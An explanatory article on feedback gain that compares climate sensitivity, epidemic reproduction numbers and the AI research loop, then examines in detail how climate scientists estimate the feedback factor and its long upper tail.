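# Estimating feedback gain in climate, epidemics and AI capability growth

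## What separates amplification from a runaway

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as part of its own input. Warming puts more water vapour into the air, which traps heat and warms the planet further. One infected person infects others, who then infect more people. Engineers at AI companies use AI models to write code and run experiments that help build the next model. Feedback is positive when the returning output reinforces the original change.

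Whether a positive feedback loop runs away depends on how much of each change comes back. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback analysis for earth scientists, describes the idea that positive feedback implies a runaway as a fairly common misconception. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and economists of AI each have a number for the amount that comes back, and in all three fields the threshold is 1. A disturbance shrinks on each trip round the loop if the number is below 1 (a subcritical process) and grows if it is above 1 (a supercritical process).

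According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of the AI feedback loop already operates, and AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. The loop's strength is much less certain.

### One disturbance, followed round the loop

Suppose a disturbance of size 1 enters a loop that returns a fraction f of whatever passes through it. After one trip, f comes back. That amount goes round again and returns as f × f, or f², and the next trip returns f³. The total effect, counting the original disturbance, is

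1 + f + f² + f³ + …

If f = 0.65, the contributions are 1, 0.65, 0.42, 0.27, 0.18 and so on, and the running total goes 1, 1.65, 2.07, 2.35, 2.53. After ten contributions it is 2.82. It never passes 2.86, because each addition is too small to close the remaining gap.

A quicker way to find that limit is to call the total S. Everything after the first term is the whole series multiplied by f, so S = 1 + fS, which rearranges to S = 1/(1 − f). With f = 0.65, this is 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

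At f = 1, each trip around the loop adds 1, so the total grows without limit. At f = 1.1, each addition is larger than the last. The first ten sum to about 16 and the first fifty to about 1,160. The formula 1/(1 − f) wrongly gives −10 in this case because it is derived from S = 1 + fS, which is valid only if the total S is finite.

A feedback loop can amplify a disturbance many times over without running away if f, the fraction of each change it returns, is below 1. A loop that returns 0.5 of each change doubles the original disturbance, one that returns 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and one that returns 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred, but in all three cases the total settles.

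Whether a positive feedback runs away depends on the ratio of each addition to the one before. In a comment on Colose's *More on feedbacks* (2010), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, a reader objected that any positive feedback must grow without end, just as a bank account does whether it pays 1% or 101%. The account does grow without end, even at 1%, because the old balance stays in place and keeps earning interest. On $100, the first year's interest is $1 and the second year's is $1.01, so each addition is 1.01 times the last, which is above the threshold of 1. In the worked example above, each addition is 0.65 times the last, so the total levels off.

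### The same sum in warming and in outbreaks

In climate science, forcing is an outside push on the planet's energy balance, such as added carbon dioxide, and is measured in watts per square metre. The feedback factor, f, is the share of a temperature change that returns as further temperature change. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) puts the long-run warming from a sustained doubling of carbon dioxide at about 1.2°C without feedback, and uses 0.65 as a typical value of f in climate models. With these values, the first trip round the feedback loop adds 0.78°C, the second adds 0.51°C, and the total warming approaches about 3.4°C. The gain, G, is the ratio of the final response to the response without feedback, here about 2.9.

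The separate trips are just a way of doing the calculation. Water vapour responds while warming is still under way, and Roe gets the same result by solving a single equation for the end state. The formula also has no units, so it holds for any linear feedback problem, as Frierson (2025) points out in the textbook chapter *Feedback*. "Linear" here means that the loop returns the same fraction of any change, large or small.

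A disease outbreak spreads in actual rounds, with each group of infected people infecting the next. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes; epidemiologists write R0 for its value in a population where everyone is susceptible. If one person brings in a disease with R = 0.65, that person infects 0.65 others on average, those infect 0.42 between them, and so on, for an average outbreak of about 2.9 cases, including the first. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses 1/(1 − R0) as the mean outbreak size for diseases that cross from animals to people, whenever R0 is below 1. The mean is 1.1 cases at R0 = 0.1 and ten at R0 = 0.9, though neither disease can sustain itself.

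*Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) studies "stuttering chains" of infection, which start from an outside source and always die out. For monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, it estimates R at 0.30, which implies about 1.4 cases per chain.

These are averages over many introductions, whereas 3.4°C is a prediction for one planet. Most people who bring in a weakly transmissible disease infect nobody, and a few start long chains. Chance also matters above the threshold. According to Arinaminpathy and McLean, a disease with R0 = 2 introduced by a single case has an even chance of dying out, because the first few people infected may happen not to pass it on.

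### What the loop acts on

The same arithmetic applies to different kinds of quantity in the climate and in epidemics. Climate feedback acts on a level, the temperature. If the forcing is held constant and f is below 1, the temperature rises to a new value and stays there. In an epidemic, the feedback acts on a count of infections, each of which ends in recovery or death, so a subcritical disease disappears unless new cases keep arriving from outside.

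In AI research, the feedback loop acts on a growth rate. Researchers try to raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability. Their improvements accumulate, because a better training method found this year is still in use next year. More capable models add to the research effort and so affect how fast improvements accumulate.

Economists use elasticities to describe the strength of each link in such a loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more computing power for experiments raised a laboratory's research output by 0.4%, the elasticity would be 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 1% rise in the capability of models raises research effort by 0.5%, that a lasting 1% rise in research effort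 eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1.2%, and that capability rises by the same percentage as efficiency. The original 1% rise in capability then leads to a further rise of 0.6%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the elasticities around the AI research loop in this way to get the loop gain, k, whose threshold is again 1.

AI progress can continue, and even be fast, with a loop gain below 1. Its speed depends on outside inputs, meaning everything that drives progress other than feedback from AI itself (human researchers, purchased computing power and data). If these inputs stay constant, algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, but at a falling growth rate. If they keep growing, they can sustain the growth rate indefinitely, and the feedback multiplies it. For example, suppose growth in outside inputs alone would double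 algorithmic efficiency every three years. With a loop gain of 0.65 and constant elasticities, the steady growth rate is 1/(1 − 0.65) times as high, so efficiency doubles in slightly more than a year. Although a disease with R = 0.65 dies out, AI research with k = 0.65 can therefore advance very quickly for as long as spending on staff and chips keeps rising.

| | What circulates | Outside push | Threshold | What ends a runaway |
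|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Temperature change | Forcing, such as added carbon dioxide | f = 1 | The oceans run out, or the planet gets hot enough to shed heat at shorter wavelengths |
| Epidemic | Infections | Cases from another place or species | R = 1 | Too few people left to infect, or control measures |
| AI research | Improvements in AI | Researchers, purchased computing power, data | k = 1 | Harder research problems, shortages of computing power or data, human decisions |

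The last column has an entry in every row because no real process follows the series to infinity. Roe notes that once f reaches 1, some physical process missing from the simple model must eventually bring about a new equilibrium. Colose goes further and attributes the infinity at f = 1 to the assumption of linearity. Beyond that point there may be a true runaway, or only a small change in temperature. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* simulates two outbreaks among 50 people, with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 2.5. Both took hold, then ended because so many transmissions reached people who had already had the infection. A number above 1 therefore describes how a disturbance behaves now, while how far the process goes depends on whatever stops it.

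### Feedback, speed, acceleration and singularity

Much of the argument about AI mixes claims that need different evidence, partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI development without human help. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, which seems the better question because recursive self-improvement began long ago on the loosest definition.

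Positive feedback is common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies arguably have some such loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of AI research that the existence of a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

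Fast growth does not by itself indicate a runaway, since it can come entirely from outside the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, more computing power or more staff speeds up progress without moving the system across the threshold, so rapid progress can be subcritical. A system that has only just become supercritical also amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary improvement.

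Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than either. It means that the growth rate of AI capability rises while outside inputs stay constant, and it requires a loop gain above 1. The acceleration may be temporary, because AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and the remaining parts then dominate the cost. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

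Some equations have a finite-time singularity, meaning that their solutions pass every finite level before a fixed date. Let A stand for capability, starting at 1, and let its speed of increase per year equal A². Then A reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and it has no finite value at the end of the first year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that acceleration can also continue forever without a singularity. If the speed of increase is A multiplied by its natural logarithm, and A starts at 2, then A reaches about 7 after one year, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. The growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date.

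Ord also recounts a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers running on computers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The waiting times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings occur within that period. Here, the geometric series describes the time each round takes, and its ratio below 1 produces the singularity. Any fixed minimum on that time, such as the weeks it takes to train a model or build a chip, rules the singularity out, although growth could still be extremely fast. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity, so the practical dispute is about how strong any acceleration would be and how long it would last.

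Whether AI progress runs away depends on the feedback gain, which researchers have only begun to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the feedback loop below the runaway threshold but strengthening, and the METR note does not rule out a substantial acceleration. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have worked on the equivalent problem for decades, and some of their difficulties seem similar. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith point out that R for a subcritical disease can't be estimated from the total number of cases alone, because the total combines infections caught from other people with infections from outside. Epidemiologists can often separate the two by sorting cases into chains, each with a known start. A chart of AI capability similarly combines the effects of feedback and growing budgets, but there is no record of which earlier improvements made later ones possible.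 Which of the epidemiologists' and climate scientists' methods for estimating the gain can be used for AI research without such a record?

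## The climate feedback factor and the long upper tail of warming

Climate scientists get the feedback factor, f, from the planet's energy balance because they, too, have no record of which earlier warming caused which later warming. They estimate how much more heat Earth sends to space for each degree it warms, and how much of that extra loss the feedbacks cancel.

### From the energy balance to f

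Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat to space, and its average temperature holds steady when the two are equal. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces the outgoing heat by about 4 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it again radiates as much as it absorbs.

Suppose first that only the temperature changes. A body without an atmosphere radiates σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a physical constant, so each degree of warming adds about 4σT³ to the outgoing heat. At 255 K, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates, this is about 3.8 W/m² per degree. The inverse, written λ0, is the warming per W/m² of forcing, which Roe and Baker give as 0.26°C. Real air absorbs part of the outgoing heat, and in climate models λ0 is 0.30 or slightly more. Doubling CO2 adds about 4 W/m² of forcing, so the warming per doubling without feedback is 0.30 × 4, or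 1.2°C.

Now let each degree of warming also trap a further c watts per square metre, for example by adding water vapour. If F is the forcing and ΔT the total warming, the new balance requires

ΔT = λ0 × (F + c × ΔT)

Moving the ΔT terms to one side gives ΔT × (1 − λ0 × c) = λ0 × F. The product λ0 × c is the feedback factor f, so

ΔT = λ0 × F / (1 − f)

Dividing by the warming without feedback, λ0 × F, leaves the same gain as before, G = 1/(1 − f).

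Unlike the sum over trips round the loop, this derivation gives f a physical meaning, as the fraction of the extra outgoing radiation that feedbacks cancel. Without feedback, each degree of warming sends an extra 3.3 W/m² to space. If f = 0.65, feedbacks cancel 2.2 of that, leaving only about 1.2 W/m² per degree, so the planet must warm by 3.4°C to offset a forcing of 4 W/m². At f = 1, feedbacks cancel all of it, and no amount of warming restores the balance.

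James Hansen and colleagues swapped the terms "gain" and "feedback factor" in 1984. According to Roe and Baker, much of the climate literature followed them, while other papers kept the electrical engineers' usage, which Roe and Baker prefer. The value of f also depends on what counts as the system without feedback, so Roe warns against directly comparing feedback factors that researchers calculated from different starting points.

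### Feedbacks add in f, not in degrees

Several feedbacks operate at once, and each traps its own amount of heat per degree of warming. These amounts add, so the feedback factors add too. Roe and Baker list averages that Soden and Held calculated from a set of climate models: 0.31 for water vapour combined with the lapse rate (how fast air cools with height), 0.22 for clouds and 0.09 for albedo (the share of sunlight the planet reflects). The total is 0.62, which implies 3.2°C of warming per doubling of CO2.

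The feedbacks together cause more warming than the sum of what each would cause alone. Acting alone on the basic 1.2°C, the water vapour and lapse rate feedback would add 0.54°C, clouds 0.34°C and albedo 0.12°C. Adding these to the basic warming gives only 2.2°C, about 1°C less than when the feedbacks act together. The difference arises because each feedback responds to the warming caused by the others. Extra water vapour traps heat, which melts ice, and the darker surface then warms the air, which holds still more vapour. The warming from the albedo feedback therefore depends on which other feedbacks are present. It adds 0.12°C on its own, but 0.6°C in a climate that already has the others.

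In the same set of models, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 0.12 for the cloud feedback, 0.04 for water vapour and lapse rate, and 0.02 for albedo. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total feedback is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, or 0.13. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from clouds, although water vapour is the stronger feedback.

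The errors may not be independent. In *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, Huybers (2010) examined 12 model runs and found that models with a strong cloud feedback tend to have weaker albedo and water vapour feedbacks. This compensation narrows the 95% range for warming per doubling from 1.9–8.0°C to 2.1–5.5°C. The upper limit therefore depends heavily on whether feedbacks in the real climate compensate in the same way.

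### How a symmetric error becomes a long tail

In their main example, Roe and Baker give f a mean of 0.65, which implies 3.4°C of warming, and a standard deviation of 0.13. The warming is 2.5°C if f is one standard deviation below the mean (0.52) and 5.5°C if it is one above (0.78), so the same change in f lowers the warming by 0.9°C or raises it by 2.0°C. At two standard deviations from the mean, the warming is 2.0°C or 13°C.

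A short calculation shows how the error grows. If f rises by a small amount e, the gain rises by

1/(1 − f − e) − 1/(1 − f) = e / [(1 − f) × (1 − f − e)]

When e is much smaller than 1 − f, the two factors in the denominator are almost equal, so the rise is approximately e/(1 − f)², or G² × e. At f = 0.65, G² is about 8, and an error of 0.01 in f changes the warming by 0.1°C. At f = 0.9, G² is 100, and the same error changes it by more than 1°C. The approximation applies to anything that follows 1/(1 − f), including the steady growth rate of AI progress when the loop gain is constant and below 1. It is reliable only for small errors. At f = 0.65, it gives a change of 1.3°C in either direction for an error of 0.13, which overstates the fall in warming and understates the rise.

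The tail is long because a wide range of high temperatures corresponds to a narrow range of f. Warming of 3 to 4°C corresponds to f between 0.60 and 0.70, while warming of 9 to 10°C corresponds to f between 0.867 and 0.880. A modest probability that f is close to 0.9 therefore spreads over many degrees of warming.

### Whether better knowledge of f trims the tail

Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable improvements in the understanding of climate processes would not greatly narrow the estimated range of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They offered this as a likely reason why the range had barely changed in thirty years.

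The argument has three premises: that f stays the same as the planet warms, that the errors in f follow a broad, symmetric bell curve, and that the chance of high warming is the right measure of progress. For high warming, Roe and Baker paid particular attention to the interval from 4.5 to 8°C, just above the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave at the time.

In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) kept the same formula, calling f the "feedback gain", but criticised the measure of progress and called Roe and Baker's result a mathematical artefact. The numbers below come from a bell curve for f with a mean of 0.65, with any f of 1 or more counted as warming above 8°C.

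| Standard deviation of f | Width of the middle half of the warming estimates | Chance of more than 4.5°C | Chance of 4.5 to 8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.1°C | 34% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 1.8°C | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 1.4°C | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.7°C | 5% | 5% | under 0.01% |

Halving the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance of 4.5 to 8°C at 18%, as Roe and Baker noticed, but it narrows the middle half of the estimates by slightly more than half, from 3.1 to 1.4°C. Hannart and colleagues explain that the 4.5 to 8°C interval is misleading because the chance of landing in it doesn't rise steadily with uncertainty. The chance would be zero if f were known exactly. It rises as f becomes less certain, levels off, and falls again when the distribution is so wide that much of it lies beyond 8°C. Near the peak, changing the standard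 deviation hardly affects the chance. Hannart and colleagues also estimate that the standard deviation is already about 0.09, where reducing it further has a larger effect. Between 0.10 and 0.05, the chance of 4.5 to 8°C drops from 18% to 5%.

They also pointed out that the bell curve never reaches zero, so it gives some probability to values of f of 1 or more, where the formula does not hold. Roe and Baker's model therefore has to cut the curve off at 1. Even then, the small probability just below 1 makes the tail so heavy that the average warming is infinite. Hannart and colleagues treat this as an inconvenience, since their result on spread does not need a bell curve. The problem also matters little for moderately high warming. With a standard deviation of 0.13, only about 0.4% of the curve lies at 1 or above, and when Roe and Baker removed every value of f that implied more than 8°C,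 the rest of the distribution barely changed.

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, objected to the constant f. If the planet sheds heat more readily as it gets hotter, the balance gains an extra term:

F = (1 − f) × ΔT / λ0 + a × ΔT²

At f = 1 the first term vanishes, and the warming is the square root of F/a, which is large if a is small but never infinite. The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the size of a. *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)* (Roe and Baker, 2011) collects twelve values from eight published modelling studies. All lie between about −0.06 and +0.06 W/m² per degree squared, too small to remove the skew, and the four negative values increase it. *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* (Zaliapin and Ghil, 2011) answers that these values still leave out higher-order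 terms and that Roe and Baker used the wrong expression for a. Zaliapin and Ghil accept that a broad, symmetric spread in f combined with a linear response produces a strong skew, but see no good reason to assume either.

Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, asked how far the premises would have to change for the skew to disappear. They measured skew as the distance from the median to the 95th percentile divided by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median, a ratio that equals 1 for a symmetric distribution. Roe and Baker's distribution has a median of 3.4°C and 5th and 95th percentiles of 2.1 and 8.6°C, so its ratio is 4.0. The standard deviation of f would have to fall ten-thousandfold to bring the ratio down to about 1 if nothing else changed. Changing a alone would require a value of 1.2, twenty times the largest in the published studies.

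Halving the score to 2 takes a much smaller change. A standard deviation of 0.07 would be enough, as would a value of 0.11 for a. Roe and Armour regard even changes of this size as implausible, but 0.07 is close to the 0.09 that Hannart and colleagues considered current. Roe and Armour also concede that better knowledge of f narrows the range by any measure. Their remaining point is that the chance of more than 4.5°C is "stubbornly persistent". In the table, it falls only from 26% to 20% when the standard deviation drops from 0.13 to 0.10, and falls sharply only when the standard deviation drops further.

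Roe and Baker were right that a substantially positive f magnifies errors, and that a roughly symmetric error in f gives a skewed range of warming. Their claim that research on feedbacks can do little to narrow the range does not hold up, because it depends on one interval and on a standard deviation that happens to lie where the curve is flat. Roe and Armour expected further progress on the tail to come from combining several estimates of sensitivity, or from comparing models with observations in more detail than a global average allows.

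Warming in the upper tail would also take a very long time to arrive. Roe shows that the time a climate takes to settle grows in proportion to the gain, or to the square of the gain if heat spreads gradually into the deep ocean. A climate with f = 0.78 therefore takes between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long to warm by 5.5°C as one with f = 0.65 takes to warm by 3.4°C.

### Why climate scientists hold that Earth is below f = 1

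A bell curve for f represents researchers' uncertainty, but the part of it above 1 conflicts with other things they know about the climate. An f below 1 means that the planet sends more heat to space, on balance, when it warms. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012), a review of the physics, describes this as Earth's current, ordinary regime. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023) reproduced it in a three-dimensional climate model. As the researchers raised the incoming sunlight in steps, the outgoing heat increased roughly linearly with surface temperature for as long as the climate could reach a balance.

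The persistence of the present climate is also evidence that f is not above 1. If it were, ordinary weather would soon push the climate away from its present state. Zaliapin and Ghil make the general point that nobody would observe such an unstable equilibrium in practice.

Past climates also limit how close f can be to 1. Some large sets of model runs include sensitivities above 10°C, which need an f of at least 0.88, and Goldblatt and Watson judge these sensitivities inconsistent with what geologists know of past climates. But the limit is loose, and f may have varied. Roe and Baker think the warm Eocene epoch and the "snowball Earth" episodes, when ice may have covered the planet, suggest that the climate was at times acutely sensitive. Past temperatures stayed within bounds, which rules out a lasting runaway but still allows f to have been high for a while.

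### What a runaway greenhouse would require

A runaway greenhouse depends on a limit to the heat that a wet atmosphere can radiate. Goldblatt and Watson call it a common misconception that the runaway is just the familiar water vapour feedback carried further. Heat escapes to space mostly from the level above which the air is thin enough to let it through. In a hot atmosphere made largely of water vapour, that level is high up and stays at nearly the same temperature however hot the surface becomes. Further surface warming adds vapour below that level without increasing the outgoing heat. The feedbacks then cancel all the extra heat loss that the warming would otherwise cause, which is the condition f = 1.

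Goldblatt and Watson put the ceiling on outgoing radiation at around 300 W/m², and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a range of published values from 280 to 310 W/m² for a planet of Earth's mass. Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight. If it absorbed more than the ceiling, the surface would heat until the oceans had evaporated. Its temperature would stabilise only near 1,400 K, when the surface would be hot enough to glow at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

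Added carbon dioxide warms the surface, but outgoing heat still only has to match absorbed sunlight, which stays below the ceiling on outgoing heat. This is why Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide almost certainly cannot start a runaway by itself. It does reduce the amount of sunlight needed to start one. In Chaverot and colleagues' model, a runaway begins at 400 W/m² of incoming sunlight without carbon dioxide and at 375 W/m² with 376 parts per million. Today's value is about 342 W/m². *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026), which uses a simpler model, places the limit at 1.071 times present sunlight, with the surface at about 325 K (52°C).

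A darker planet could have the same effect as a brighter sun. Using the lowest ceiling, 285 W/m², Goldblatt and Watson calculate that Earth would have to absorb another 45 W/m² by reflecting 16% of sunlight instead of 30%. Turning all land into ocean would add 5 W/m², and removing every low cloud would add 25 W/m². They do not completely rule out a runaway, because scientists understand clouds in hot, steamy atmospheres poorly. They expect the brightening sun to cause a runaway in about two billion years.

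Some of the public disagreement comes from the word "runaway". Goldblatt and Watson quote Hansen's 2009 warning that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would make a Venus-like outcome a "dead certainty". The simulations in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) showed no such instability at any plausible human-made forcing. The same paper notes that people also use "runaway greenhouse" for much milder events, such as the collapse of ice sheets, which it describes as possible. A "moist greenhouse" falls between these extremes and is a stable but far hotter climate with a lot of water vapour. Goldblatt and Watson cite an estimate that reaching it would take more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

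A tipping point, by contrast, is a threshold at which the climate leaves one stable state and moves to another. Zaliapin and Ghil illustrate it with a simple model in which ice reflects sunlight. At today's sunlight, the model has a warm stable state, a frozen one, and an unstable state between them. If sunlight falls by about 10%, the warm state disappears and the planet freezes over. During the transition, f exceeds 1 because each degree of cooling adds enough ice to cause more than another degree. Once ice covers the whole planet, it can't spread further, and f drops below 1 again. Roe and Baker reply that the model puts today's temperature at 300 K, about 12 degrees too high, and that more complete models give little support for a global tipping point in the range of climates people can reasonably expect.

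A long upper tail does not imply that a tipping point is near. In the model described in *Extreme sensitivity and climate tipping points* (2019), the distribution of sensitivity stays skewed even when the ice feedback is weakened until only one stable state remains. The strength of the feedbacks still varies with temperature, which is enough to produce the tail.

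## How climate scientists estimate feedback

Climate scientists cannot measure f directly, so they infer it from four kinds of evidence: the physics of each feedback, the warming since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and comparisons of climate models with present-day observations. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined the first three and used the fourth as a check. Before this review, the usual range for climate sensitivity was still 1.5 to 4.5°C, which an American panel had proposed in 1979.

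All four methods estimate L, the extra heat that Earth sends to space per degree of warming once the feedbacks have acted. L is about 3.2 × (1 − f) W/m² per degree, so an estimate of L also gives f. Sherwood and colleagues put the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 4.0 W/m², which makes the sensitivity 4.0/L. They define sensitivity from the warming over the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, which largely leaves out slow changes such as melting ice sheets.

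### Adding up the processes

The most direct method is to estimate each feedback separately and add the results. Sherwood and colleagues settled on these values, counting heat trapped as positive and heat lost as negative.

| Process | Effect per degree of warming (W/m²) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra radiation from a warmer planet | −3.20 | 0.10 |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.15 | 0.15 |
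| Surface reflectivity (albedo) | +0.30 | 0.15 |
| Clouds | +0.45 | 0.33 |
| Stratosphere | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Ozone, airborne particles and other changes in the air | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Total | −1.30 | 0.44 |

L is therefore 1.30, the sensitivity is 3.1°C, and f is 1.90/3.20, or 0.59.

The evidence differs from row to row. Basic thermodynamics implies that warmer air holds more water vapour, and satellite observations and climate models both show that relative humidity changes little as the air warms. Water vapour and lapse rate share a row because a model that overestimates one tends to overestimate the opposing effect of the other, so the errors largely cancel. For surface reflectivity, year-to-year observations and models both give about 0.3. Sherwood and colleagues doubled the apparent uncertainty because the known faults in these estimates do not all bias them in the same direction.

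Cloud feedbacks are harder to estimate because different types of cloud respond differently, and most climate models cannot resolve the air motions that form them. Sherwood and colleagues estimated six cloud feedbacks separately, using satellite records of how clouds vary with sea temperature and simulations fine enough to reproduce the turbulence inside a cloud. Low clouds over tropical oceans become sparser as the sea warms and let in more sunlight (+0.25). High clouds rise and so stay cold while the surface warms, which limits the heat they radiate (+0.20). Low clouds over mid-latitude oceans and clouds over land also decrease (+0.12 and +0.08). The broad, anvil-shaped clouds at the tops of tropical storms probably shrink, which lets more heat escape (−0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20). The estimated feedback from changes in the brightness of low clouds at high latitudes is zero.

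To check whether the sum of individual feedbacks leaves anything out, climate scientists compare year-to-year changes in the planet's total radiation and its temperature. This comparison should capture every fast feedback, including ones that nobody has listed. The better studies gave values of L between 1.13 and 1.25, close to the sum in the table. But the result depends on the years chosen. One group found 1.18 for 2001–2013 and only 0.27 for 2001–2015. Taken literally, two more years of data raised the estimated sensitivity from 3.4 to 15°C, although the error bars on L, about 0.5 either way, overlap.

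The method also needs an assumption about how errors in the separate feedbacks are correlated. Sherwood and colleagues treated them as independent. The compensation Huybers found between model feedbacks would make the total more certain. But in *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect* (2026), a collection of European Geosciences Union conference abstracts, Hugo Lambert and colleagues report that including correlations between feedbacks increases the standard deviation of the total by about 30%. That would raise it from 0.44 to 0.57, and would raise the upper end of the 66% range for sensitivity, from this method alone, from 4.6°C to about 5.3°C.

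### The energy budget since the nineteenth century

The second method treats the whole planet as one object and needs no list of feedbacks. Suppose the forcing has increased by F since the nineteenth century and the planet has warmed by ΔT. Part of the forcing, N, is still heating the oceans. The extra heat that the warmer planet sends to space must offset the rest, so

L = (F − N) / ΔT

Sherwood and colleagues compare 1861–1880 with 2006–2018. Their central values are 1.83 W/m² for F, 0.6 W/m² for N and 1.03°C for ΔT. These give L = (1.83 − 0.6)/1.03 = 1.19 and a sensitivity of about 3.3°C. Each row below sets one input to the low and high ends of its 5–95% range and keeps the others at their central values.

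| Input | Central value | 5–95% range | Resulting sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 1.03°C | 0.89 to 1.17 | 2.9 to 3.8°C |
| Heat uptake | 0.6 W/m² | 0.3 to 0.9 | 2.7 to 4.4°C |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide | 4.0 W/m² | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2.9 to 3.8°C |
| Total forcing since 1861–1880 | 1.83 W/m² | −0.03 to 2.71 | 2.0°C to no upper limit |

Uncertainty in total forcing causes most of the error in the sensitivity estimate because the formula divides by forcing minus heat uptake. At a forcing of 1.0 W/m², subtracting heat uptake leaves only 0.4 W/m², which gives a sensitivity of 10°C. At 0.6 W/m², nothing is left and the formula divides by zero, as 1/(1 − f) does at f = 1.

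Most of the uncertainty in total forcing comes from aerosols, fine particles from burning fuel and other human activity. They reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, so they have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Researchers know the greenhouse contribution fairly well. For aerosols, Sherwood and colleagues used a 5–95% range from −0.37 to −3.15 W/m², because neither direct observations nor cloud physics tightly constrains how strongly the particles alter clouds. With full distributions for every input, their calculation gave a median sensitivity of 3.1°C and a 5–95% range of 1.9 to 14.4°C. With the narrower aerosol estimate from the IPCC's 2013 report, it gave a median of 2.5°C and a range of 1.7 to 5.1°C. By contrast, removing 90% of the uncertainty in warming and heat uptake made little difference.

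Working out the aerosol effect from the observed warming would be circular here, because a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling and an insensitive one with weak cooling can produce the same temperature record. Some researchers try to tell these two cases apart by timing and geography, because aerosol pollution changed differently over time from greenhouse gases and was concentrated in different places. One such study estimated the sensitivity at 1.3 to 3.1°C. Sherwood and colleagues did not use this approach for their main estimate because the history and distribution of aerosol forcing are uncertain.

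The energy budget is better at setting a lower limit on sensitivity. The planet has already warmed by about 1°C under a forcing almost certainly smaller than that of doubled carbon dioxide, and the oceans are still taking up heat. A sensitivity of 1.5°C or less is therefore very hard to defend. The lower limit may rise as the planet warms. Warming averaged 1.26°C above the 1850–1900 level in 2016–2025, partly because aerosol cooling has weakened, according to Forster, Walsh and colleagues in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*.

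### The pattern effect

The energy budget could give the wrong sensitivity for the future even with perfect values for F, N and ΔT, because the strength of the feedbacks depends on where the surface warms as well as how much. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect.

The climate system damps a degree of surface warming in the western tropical Pacific much more strongly than a degree in the east. In the west, warm air rises and carries heat high into the atmosphere, where it spreads across the tropics. The warmer upper air sends more heat to space and makes it harder for the air below to rise, which favours low, reflective clouds over cooler seas. In the east, air sinks on average, so extra warmth at the surface stays near the surface, makes it easier for the air there to rise and thins the low clouds.

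Over the historical period, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little. Climate models predict that both will eventually catch up, and reconstructions of past climates support this. If so, clouds have been limiting warming only temporarily, and the historical estimate of L is too high.

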